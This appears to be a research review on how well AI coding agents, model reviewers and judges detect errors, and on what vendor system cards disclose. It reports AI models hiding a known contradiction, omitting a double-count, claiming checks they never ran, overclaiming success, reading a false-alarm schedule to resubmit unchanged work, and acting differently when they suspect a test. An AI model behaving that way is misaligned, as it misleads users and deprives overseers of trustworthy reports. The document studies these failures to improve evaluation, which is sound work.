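The other three, Claude Fable 5 and two GLM models, accepted 90% to 95% of the wrong code. The GPT models caught far more of it, but only because they rejected about half of all the code they checked.

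Agents in BOBA-Bench newly broke something in 8.6% of requests, or 86 out of 1,000. At the rates in the table, Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of those 86 submissions and 71 of the 914 correct ones, leaving an error rate of 7.3% among the submissions it accepted. GPT-6 Astra would reject 51 wrong submissions and 534 correct ones, leaving an error rate of 8.4%. Reviewers may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary requests, because the agent had failed every request in the paired test at least once.

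Running their own tests made little difference to the reviewers' error rates. The reviewers ran tests in at least 94% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes no error rate by more than two percentage points. The wrong version failed these tests and the correct version passed them in 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

The reviewers were not told which model had written the code, yet some accepted their own more often. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Starting a new conversation therefore doesn't remove all of a model's bias towards its own work. Using a different model as the reviewer catches more errors, but the GPT models also rejected more correct code when it came from other models (45% to 61%) than when it was their own (14% to 34%).

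### Finding the mistake in a log

A judge that reads a run's log can follow each step instead of seeing only the finished code. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their labelled runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six models to name the first wrong step. The table shows how often the models named the exact step.

| Judge | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
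| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Software runs average 28 steps, so a random guess at which step contains the mistake would be right about 4% of the time. The judges clearly get useful information from the logs, and they often come close. GPT-5.5 landed within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the software runs, which could save a person a lot of reading. The higher scores on biological data come from 38 failed runs, and runs in that set average only 10 steps.

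The judges also had to detect whether a run contained a mistake at all. Rahman and colleagues consider this much easier, because the best F1 scores were 70% on software runs and 88% on terminal runs. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and almost any method scores high on it when most runs contain a mistake. A rule that flags every run would score 68% on software runs and 86% on terminal runs. Only GPT-5.5 beat that rule on software runs, by about two points.

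The false-alarm rates here are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity figures. On software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the runs with a mistake and 55% of those without one, for a J of 0.27. Opus 4.6 flagged 32% and 17%, for a J of 0.15. As in BOBA-Bench, the GPT model was stricter than the Claude model. On terminal runs, Opus 4.6 had the higher J (0.41 against 0.18), so a judge that does well on one kind of work may not do well on another. These models are a generation or more behind the newest ones, which might score higher.

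### Judges and false claims of success

When a customer-service agent says it has issued a refund, a judge can check that specific claim. Advani used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same score used earlier for detecting failed runs, to measure how well judges separate false successes from genuine ones. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a method rates a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one, with 0.5 as chance.

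Five judge models assessed runs from τ²-bench under several kinds of instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.58 with that message in place. When it also received the task's full requirements, it scored 0.63. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't set a limit for current models.

Advani traces much of the problem to confident wording. When the judges compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with runs in which it admitted failure, they rated the admitted failure as more suspicious in 70% to 82% of pairs. A developer who used such a judge to reward agents in training would encourage false claims. Smyth and colleagues suggested something similar as a possible cause of overclaiming.

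Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count the words and word pairs in a run and learn which ones accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. The labels came partly from phrases in the closing message, which could have made the problem artificially easy, but a classifier trained without that message did almost as well as one trained on it.

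These classifiers recognise how such runs are worded but don't check whether the refund exists. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, one version scored between 0.79 and 0.83. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, and both classifiers and judges changed their verdict in about 20% to 25% of cases.

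If a company had people review the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Advani compares this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is unfair because the judge was tested on about 95 false successes and 105 genuine ones. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of those runs could have found only about 21% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so the classifier's advantage on that measure stands.

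In a second comparison, on AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. This gap is weak evidence that the classifier is better at detecting failure, because every run in that test had failed. The score measures how well a method separates agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, so a judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would score about 0.5.

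### Training a model to check

General-purpose models may be poor at this kind of checking because their developers have not trained them for it. Rahman and colleagues tested this by training Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 software and terminal runs whose steps were labelled correct or incorrect. They first gave Gemini 3 Flash the right labels, had it write an explanation for each step, and trained Scout to imitate these explanations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Scout for labelling steps correctly itself.

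The reward had to be designed so that Scout couldn't earn much by always giving the same verdict. Averaging the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected would give a model that accepts every step (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. For runs with a mistake, the researchers therefore multiplied the two shares:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps rejected) + 0.3 if the verdict on the whole run is right

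Accepting everything now gives a product of 1 × 0 = 0, and rejecting everything also gives 0. The second part gives the model something to learn from before it can find individual mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake in runs it had not seen more accurately than much larger general models did. This included runs of the biological tasks, although its training contained no biology. They also used Scout to choose among several runs of the same task. The table shows how often the chosen run had solved the task, with the success rate of single runs by Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison.

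| How the run was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Single run by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Choosing with Scout raised the success rate on the biological tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%. The largest gain, on Terminal-Bench, was seven or eight tasks, and most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work. Single runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of the SWE-bench tasks, only 1.2 points less than Scout's selection.

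A small model trained on labelled mistakes chose better runs than two much larger models did, which suggests that developers can train models to check work. The method needs several complete runs per task, five on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench, and at least one of them has to be right. Users also can't tell from the method whether the chosen run is among the 22% of SWE-bench selections that fail.

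### Telling an agent that its work is wrong

Cuadron and Gupta tested how much an agent gains from a check that never errs, using the hidden tests as the check. If any tests failed after one of the first 19 requests in a chain, the agent received the specification again with a message that "the repository does not satisfy the previous specification". It had one attempt at a repair before the next request. The repair took place in a new conversation, as every request in BOBA-Bench does.

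Across ten models, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 7. The three GPT models gained between 1 and 4 points, which is within the margin of error. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points. This is probably because an agent in a new conversation has to work out what the code does before it can fix it.

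The researchers ran related trials in which the agent stayed in the conversation where it had made the mistake. The repair rates differ a good deal between these settings and should not be pooled.

| Conversation | What the agent was told | Models | Repaired after one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Verification failed | Five models | 29% to 45% of missed requests |
| Same | Which tests failed | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 46% and 47% of missed requests |
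| New | Verification failed | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% and 13% of missed requests |
| New | Which tests failed | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% and 37% of missed requests |
| New, across whole chains | Nothing | Ten models | 8% to 30% of newly failing tests |
| New, across whole chains | Verification failed | Ten models | 28% to 60% of newly failing tests |

The last two rows count individual tests instead of requests, and their percentages include tests that the agent repaired while working on the next request.

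Naming the failing tests helped much more than repeating a bare message that something was wrong. In the same conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 30% of its missed requests after one bare message and 54% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. Naming the tests once repaired about as many as three bare messages, and in new conversations it repaired more than four did. A bare message leaves the agent to guess which of its beliefs about the code is wrong. A test name such as "includes orders on the last day" would point the shop's agent to the comparison with `end`. But agents that knew the test names also changed more code, and in new conversations they broke a working test in about 12% of attempts, compared with 5% to 7% after a bare message.

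A successful repair seems to remove most of the harm a mistake does to the next request. In the same-conversation trial, agents failed the next request in 3% to 12% of cases after a repair, 23% to 31% when the mistake remained, and 4% to 17% when the earlier request had been right from the start. The repaired mistakes may have been less harmful to begin with, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

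Allowing one repair attempt for each missed request, in the same conversation, raised the share of completed chains by 8 to 16 percentage points for all five models. Fable 5, for example, went from 65.7% to 77.5%. A chain counts as completed here if the agent satisfied each request, with a repair if necessary, before moving to the next. These percentages can't be compared with the 51% and 59%, which count any chain whose final code passes.

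In their comparison of agent-written and human-written code, Cuadron and Gupta also tried a less direct outside check, making the developers' tests for earlier requests visible in the project. This raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. The agents could run these tests to see whether they had broken earlier features, though the tests also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. Changing only the harness did not help. Four models worked on the same chains under three other harnesses, and none completed more chains under any of them.

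### The cost of false alarms

Real checks sometimes reject correct work, so the researchers also sent the failure message after a randomly chosen share of correct submissions. The next table shows the share of chains that agents completed when they stayed in one conversation. Each figure comes from 100 chains and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Check | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
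| None | 44% | 49% |
| No false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| False alarm on 10% of correct work | 58% | 64% |
| False alarm on 30% of correct work | 46% | 61% |
| False alarm on 50% of correct work | 47% | 53% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm because agents damaged correct work after fewer than 2% of them. But when half of the correct submissions triggered an alarm, agents used about a third of all model calls on needless repairs, and most of the benefit was lost.

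False alarms are more harmful when the agent starts the repair in a new conversation. When the check flagged 10% of correct work, agents broke a working test in 3.5% to 11.4% of the needless repairs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 69% of these chains without a check and 76% with a perfect check, but only 67% when the check flagged half of the model's correct work.

These trials show why the model reviewers described above would make poor supervisors. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct code, a higher false-alarm rate than any in the trial. It also missed 40% of the wrong code, while the simulated check missed none. Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but would have sent the message after fewer than a quarter of the mistakes.

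The agents' reactions also depended on what they could see of the check. In the first version of the trial, the researchers stored the schedule of false alarms where the agents could read it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of chains, and it resubmitted its work unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms. When the researchers moved the files out of reach, the share of false alarms followed by unchanged work fell to 1.4%. The published results come from this second version.

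### Instructions to test better

Agents might not need a supervisor if they were told to test properly. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust program for the Zstandard data-compression format. The prompts differed only in an added instruction, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Make no mistakes". Luu ran each of 26 conditions, including one with no added instruction, 80 times at each of two effort settings. Hidden tests determined whether each program was completely correct.

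No instruction did much better than the rest, and the agents with no added instruction did well above average. Test-driven development, in which the programmer writes tests before code, did poorly. At the higher effort setting, fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better than formal methods, which use mathematical proof or exhaustive search. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of unusual or random inputs, and property-based testing checks that a general rule holds for automatically generated inputs.

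In the logs, agents often wrote their usual tests inside a new framework, or applied the technique without getting its benefit, which may explain why naming a technique achieved so little. In property-based testing, they generated random inputs that the program mostly rejected at once. They tested a feature that handles four streams of data by supplying four identical streams, which can't reveal that the program has swapped two of them. With formal methods, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. Luu saw the same habits in agents that implemented IMAP, a standard for accessing email.

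Luu's results for test-driven development are compatible with the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which tests written before the code detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues measured the tests, whereas Luu measured the finished programs, and an agent told to write tests first may still write poor ones. Luu's main comparison also covers only one model and one program, so another agent might use the techniques better.

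Agents can also try out a program the way a user would. Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, reports that this frequently reveals issues that automated tests missed. The claim comes from practical experience, without a count of successes and failures, but it is plausible because an agent that opens the shop's monthly report may notice a missing order that none of its tests looked for.

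### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone chose to test. In a machine-checked proof, the agent writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. The verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's explanation is. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from the stated definitions and assumptions.

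Writing machine-checkable proofs used to take too much work for most software. Specialists needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found in them. One proof, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

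A proof checker can't tell whether the statement is the one the user wanted. The shop's faulty function would pass a proof that it never causes a memory error, because leaving out the last day doesn't cause one. An agent could also prove that, for every possible list of orders,

total(orders, start, end) = sum of the amounts of all orders with start ≤ date < end

This statement is true of the faulty function, so the checker would be right to accept a proof of it. But the shop needed `date ≤ end`. If the same misreading shapes both the code and the statement, the proof shows that the code follows the misreading for every input and does not reveal the mistake.

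Someone who knows what the program should do therefore has to read the statement, but they can leave the proof to the checker. Reading the statement is much less work than reviewing all the code, though the errors that the expert found in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* suggest that it isn't trivial.

The same distinction applies to mathematics. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A proof checker rejects a wrong sign that invalidates a step in the formal proof, but it accepts a wrong sign in the statement being proved if that statement is provable,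 and it does not check the accompanying English text. Formalising the three withdrawn manuscripts could therefore have exposed the error if they had no proof code, but if they already had it, the error must have been in the statement or the text.

### People as reviewers

Software teams have traditionally had a colleague read each change before it goes into use. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made this unnecessary for most changes. Agents can look for defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team at lower cost. They can also examine the whole project and run its tests, unlike a person reading a list of changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and agents now produce code faster than people can read it. People who must still approve it will tend to do so because it looks right and the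 tests pass. Monperrus would have a separate agent review routine changes and reserve people for risky changes, new designs and cases where the law requires a responsible person.

This position paper reports no new experiments. As evidence that agents can review, it cites their success rate of more than 80% on repair tasks, but repairing a known problem is different from deciding whether finished work contains an unknown one. It also cites studies in which automated review comments were about as good as those of trained people. But a useful comment doesn't show that a reviewer can reliably tell wrong code from correct code, which the models in BOBA-Bench failed to do.

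Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, and proposes requiring several different agents to all approve a change. Such a panel would catch more errors, but it would also reject at least as much correct code as any one of its agents would alone. A panel that included GPT-6 Astra would have rejected at least 58% of the correct code in BOBA-Bench.

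His doubts about human reviewers have more support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a planted defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Of the 71 usable results for tasks with a defect that the checks missed, participants repaired the defect in 28 (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

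Most had done some checking of their own, as the table shows.

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the study required | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

They repaired two more defects in other ways, one of them by reading and editing the code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work, and took the result as confirmation, though these checks might not have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should be zero.

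Skill and experience with the task helped. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better.

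Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive. If the decline is real, people are less likely to catch silent errors from an agent that is usually right.

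The human participants found a larger share of the defects than the lenient models in BOBA-Bench and a smaller share than GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But the defects were different, and J cannot be calculated for people without their false-alarm rate. The tasks were also much smaller than real projects, and few participants were experts. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 13 of 21 experienced developers who regularly used coding agents named subtle bugs that pass review as a main concern.

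The study therefore supports Monperrus's claim that human approval often gives false assurance, but it doesn't show that an agent's approval is more reliable. People can also contribute their knowledge of what they wanted, which neither a model reviewer nor a proof checker has. That knowledge helped the owner of Wu's personal assistant and the scientist at Brookhaven notice errors that automated checks or agents had missed. Cuadron and Gupta accordingly advise users to try each feature before requesting the next and to tell the agent exactly what went wrong. Users can do this without reading any code, just as the shop's owner can see that March is 40 euros short.

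## What vendors claim and disclose

Few buyers can run such trials, so most rely on what vendors publish. Launch pages and user guides promote a product and explain how to use it. System cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, also describe what went wrong in testing.

### Product claims

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra says that earlier models sometimes mistook a message sent during a task for a new goal and lost track of the original request. OpenAI says Astra can take in new requirements and answer side questions "without dropping the broader task". BOBA-Bench results support the comparison: when one conversation covered the whole chain, Astra completed more chains without a mistake than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra still made mistakes in nearly half of those chains, and OpenAI's statement doesn't specify a level of performance that customers could hold it to.

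The same page quotes a customer, the legal software company Harvey, as saying that Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions". This seems to refer to gaps in legal material rather than to the model's own mistakes.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut loading times on every page of a web application, whereas Opus 5 achieved less and also changed how the application behaved. With only 40 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%. The figure measures how good the work was, not whether the model detected its own failures. To assess that, a buyer would need to know what the model reported after the one unsuccessful attempt.

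According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A proof checker can confirm a result like that without relying on the model's own verdict, but most office work has no equivalent check.

Anthropic's advice leaves users to define what counts as correct. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces launch guidance to "give Fable the success criteria to check its results against", for example with the `/goal` command in Claude Code. According to the guidance, this works the same as with previous models. If the shop's owner writes "March must total 200 euros", the agent can discover that an order is missing, but the faulty function can meet a criterion such as "all tests must pass". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* also covers behaviour that users may want to correct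 with instructions, such as ending a turn before the work is done.

None of these statements promises that a model will find its own mistakes.

### What the system cards measure

The table lists results related to false reports and missed errors. The Claude Opus 5 results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the GPT-6 Astra result comes from a safety overview by OpenAI. The Claude Fable 5 figure comes from the firm Digital Applied (2026), which took it from that model's card. The Opus 5.5 result comes from Franzen's (2026) news report, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

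| Model | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Dishonest summaries of code | 4.6%, against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | False completion claims in simulated scenarios | Similar to or lower than three recent Claude models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Planted flaws in data or analysis code that the model failed to flag | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | Seriously misleading accounts of how it reached an answer, in internal traffic | Under 0.01% of monitored outputs |
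| Claude Opus 5.5 | All measures in the simulated scenarios | Better than recent Claude models on nearly every one |
| GPT-6 Astra | Flags for more serious misbehaviour on over 54,000 internal coding tasks | About half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol |

Each row uses its own definition and tasks, so the table can't show which vendor's model reports most honestly. Even one model's results can vary widely by measure. Fable 5, listed at 4.6% in the table, falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

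Anthropic calls the simulated scenarios its automated behavioral audit. Other Claude models ran Opus 5 through about 1,600 scenarios twice each. They set the tasks, acted as the user and sometimes simulated tool results. Another model, Mythos 5, then scored Opus 5's behaviour on several dozen scales that go up to 10. One scale covers false completion claims, defined as "claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not". Another covers failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour, meaning the model leaves out something important about its own earlier actions.

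Under the first definition, an agent that reports success on a faulty function gets a bad score whether or not it knows the function is faulty. This makes sense for measuring how far to trust an agent's reports, but the score can't show how often a model notices its errors.

The score also doesn't show what share of reports are false. Mythos 5 rated nearly every conversation on every scale, including conversations where a false completion claim was unlikely. Suppose the lowest score is 1 and the model has an opportunity to make such a claim in one scenario in ten. A model that averages 7 in those scenarios and 1 in the rest scores 1.6 overall, and a model that averages 4 in them scores 1.3. A small gap on the chart can therefore reflect a big difference in behaviour, so Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

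On that basis, Opus 5 was considerably better than Opus 4.8 at disclosing bad or lazy behaviour. It misrepresented files and tool results slightly more often, but the increase was within the expected noise. Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. For that release, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents to its tests. Franzen puts the audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios. The scores in the two cards are therefore not directly comparable, although Anthropic can run older models through the new audit.

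Progress has not been uniform. In its card for Mythos 5.1, released between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It was more likely to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false.

Some tests come closer to error detection but use errors that the model didn't make. In one, the model had to use existing code to analyse a dataset, and either the code or the data contained a flaw, such as broken measurements that the code turned into zeros. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all flagged the problem every time. Anthropic describes these errors as obvious, and Tsui's experiments suggest that models correct others' errors more easily than their own.

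In another test, the model must work out why a computing job is failing, while misleading evidence suggests that a healthy machine is at fault. Opus 5 made the right decision on every problem, but that decision was always not to act, so a model that never acted would also get full marks. Anthropic points out that the older Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on this test because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

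### Mistakes the model knew about

The Opus 5 card is most informative where it quotes the model's private reasoning, which shows what the model had already worked out when it wrote its answer. In one case, the model detected a contradiction in its own work and hid it. On a multiple-choice accounting question, it calculated 3,300, which was not among the options, and guessed that the answer key would be J. It then noticed that showing one of its intermediate figures would make J look inconsistent, so it left the figure out and presented a result of about 3,600.

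In another case, an earlier version of the model noticed while auditing expenses that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap, but the final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. At that point, a tool that translates the model's internal activations into short descriptions produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", though nobody had told the model about a grader. These descriptions are interpretations and could be wrong, but the omission is visible in the text.

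The model also claimed to have made checks it hadn't. It guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. Before submitting a program, it wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" in its reasoning and never ran the code.

In one contrary example, a user asked the model to explain a feature it had built, and the model found a mistake in its own code while preparing the explanation. It fixed the mistake, added tests and told the user that the question had "exposed a real bug in what I shipped". The model detected the error itself and fully disclosed it, but only after an unrelated question led it to look at the code again.

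These examples come from internal traffic and from training. Anthropic had a model summarise roughly 1.5 million training episodes. Claude models read about 400 in full, and people examined the notable claims. The review found types of behaviour, but readers can't tell from the examples how common each type is.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, contains similar cases. In listing ways Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers, Anthropic says the model reported a production release as healthy without enough verification, said it had tested work end to end when it had not, and inferred a security issue from a test it never ran. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, counts six recurring patterns in 886 real sessions, including skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

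Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare the draft of its alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the section honest overall but identified two main shortfalls. The draft did not mention that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents to users without verifying them. It also understated internal measurements suggesting that the model made confident claims and later retracted them at an elevated rate. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to analyse work with subagents in future cards.

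Those internal measurements may be the closest a vendor comes to counting self-detection. A retraction means that the model recognised its error, but only after it had given the user a wrong answer. The count would be useful only if it separated unprompted retractions from those that followed a user's objection, and it would still leave out errors that nobody noticed. The card's account of pilot use gives no figures for the pattern, which it describes as overconfident claims "often followed by theatrical retractions". Pilot users also saw the opposite problem, in which the model kept rechecking answers it had already verified.

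Other errors fall outside all these measures because the model detects nothing wrong with its work. In a biology exercise described in the Mythos 5.2 card, the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The card calls such faults "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Even with a complete and honest report of such an idea, a researcher still needs to know the field to see what is wrong with it.

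### Why the companies' figures need care

A vendor can study unreleased versions of a model, its private reasoning and large amounts of internal work, and outsiders usually have none of these. But the vendor also chooses the definitions, which can make a problem look small. The figure of under 0.01% for misleading accounts is a share of outputs, and an agent may produce hundreds of outputs in one run. If each call to the model counts as one output, and misleading outputs occur independently at a rate of 0.01%, about 2% of runs with 200 calls would contain at least one. The figure also covers only cases that the monitoring detected and that were at least as serious as the accounting example. Yang and colleagues, who counted any unsupported claim, found at least one in 37.2% of real coding reports.

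A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, examines how often Anthropic's interpretability tools found that a model internally treated an audit scenario as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than earlier models, so counting only voiced suspicions would have missed much of this. Cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little indication of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models admit unfinished work more readily when they suspect a test, the audit makes them look more honest than they are in ordinary use.

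OpenAI acknowledges the same limitation in its card for GPT-6 Astra. It also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The halving of flags for serious misbehaviour in the coding simulation would therefore overstate the improvement if the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases, while Astra misbehaves 60 times and the monitor catches 40. Flags would halve, although misbehaviour fell by only 40%. The monitor in the simulation may, however, have been just as good at catching Astra.

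Outsiders can review how well a company documents its tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses the card's transparency and verifiability, and compares it with earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Such a review can find a missing definition, but it doesn't test the models. Maier (2026) argues in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the Opus 5.5 launch page's comparison of the model with Anthropic's previous one. He adds that a company can change the quality of a model it hosts through a setting customers can't see. He doesn't say Anthropic has done this, but the possibility means that even an accurate launch figure may not describe the service a customer gets months later.

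### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually get limited time with a new model. The nonprofit METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that external testing agreed with the company's own conclusion that the model is far from replacing its researchers. But METR examined whether the model speeds up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment, so the agreement doesn't extend to the audit scores. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 for sabotage of safety research, refusals to help with such research and the ability to recognise tests.

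In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would give some assessors more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees, an arrangement it likened to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

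In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence.

None of these assessments measures how often an agent notices an error in its own work. The closest evidence from an outside assessor is about how agents report their work. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that models "overclaim", along with cases in which agents fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. Embedded assessors with access to internal sessions could mark the errors in a sample of complete logs and count how many the agent found before anyone pointed them out. METR has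 agreements with both companies, so it could apply the same definition to Claude and GPT models, which neither company's system cards do.

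## What to ask when a vendor claims self-verification

Vendors rarely publish how often an agent notices its own errors, so customers have to ask. The reviewer who approves the purchase doesn't need to know how to program, because most of the questions are about what the vendor counted and who counted it.

### Ten questions

1. What counts as an error, and who decided? An agent that misreads a request can pass every test it writes for itself. It can also get the right result by breaking a rule. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. A sufficient answer is a written definition that covers wrong results and forbidden steps, and names the person or document that supplied the expected results. "The agent checks its work against its success criteria" is evasive if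 the agent wrote the criteria.

2. How much wrong work does the check reject, and how much correct work does it accept? The strictest model reviewers in BOBA-Bench caught more than half of the wrong code, but they also rejected more than half of the correct code. The vendor should give both percentages and the number of items behind each. A single accuracy figure is not enough.

3. Did the errors arise naturally, or did somebody plant them? Planted errors can be simpler than the ones an agent makes in practice. A good answer includes errors from ordinary sessions and explains how the evaluators found them. If the vendor planted errors, it should show that a reviewer with the right files can find them. "A challenging set of real-world bugs" leaves open where the bugs came from.

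4. Was the model checking its own work? Some reviewers in BOBA-Bench accepted their own wrong code more often than other models'. The vendor should report results for work that the same model produced, ideally in the same session. A high score for finding bugs in other people's projects doesn't answer the question. Nor does "a separate agent reviews every change", unless the vendor names the model behind that agent.

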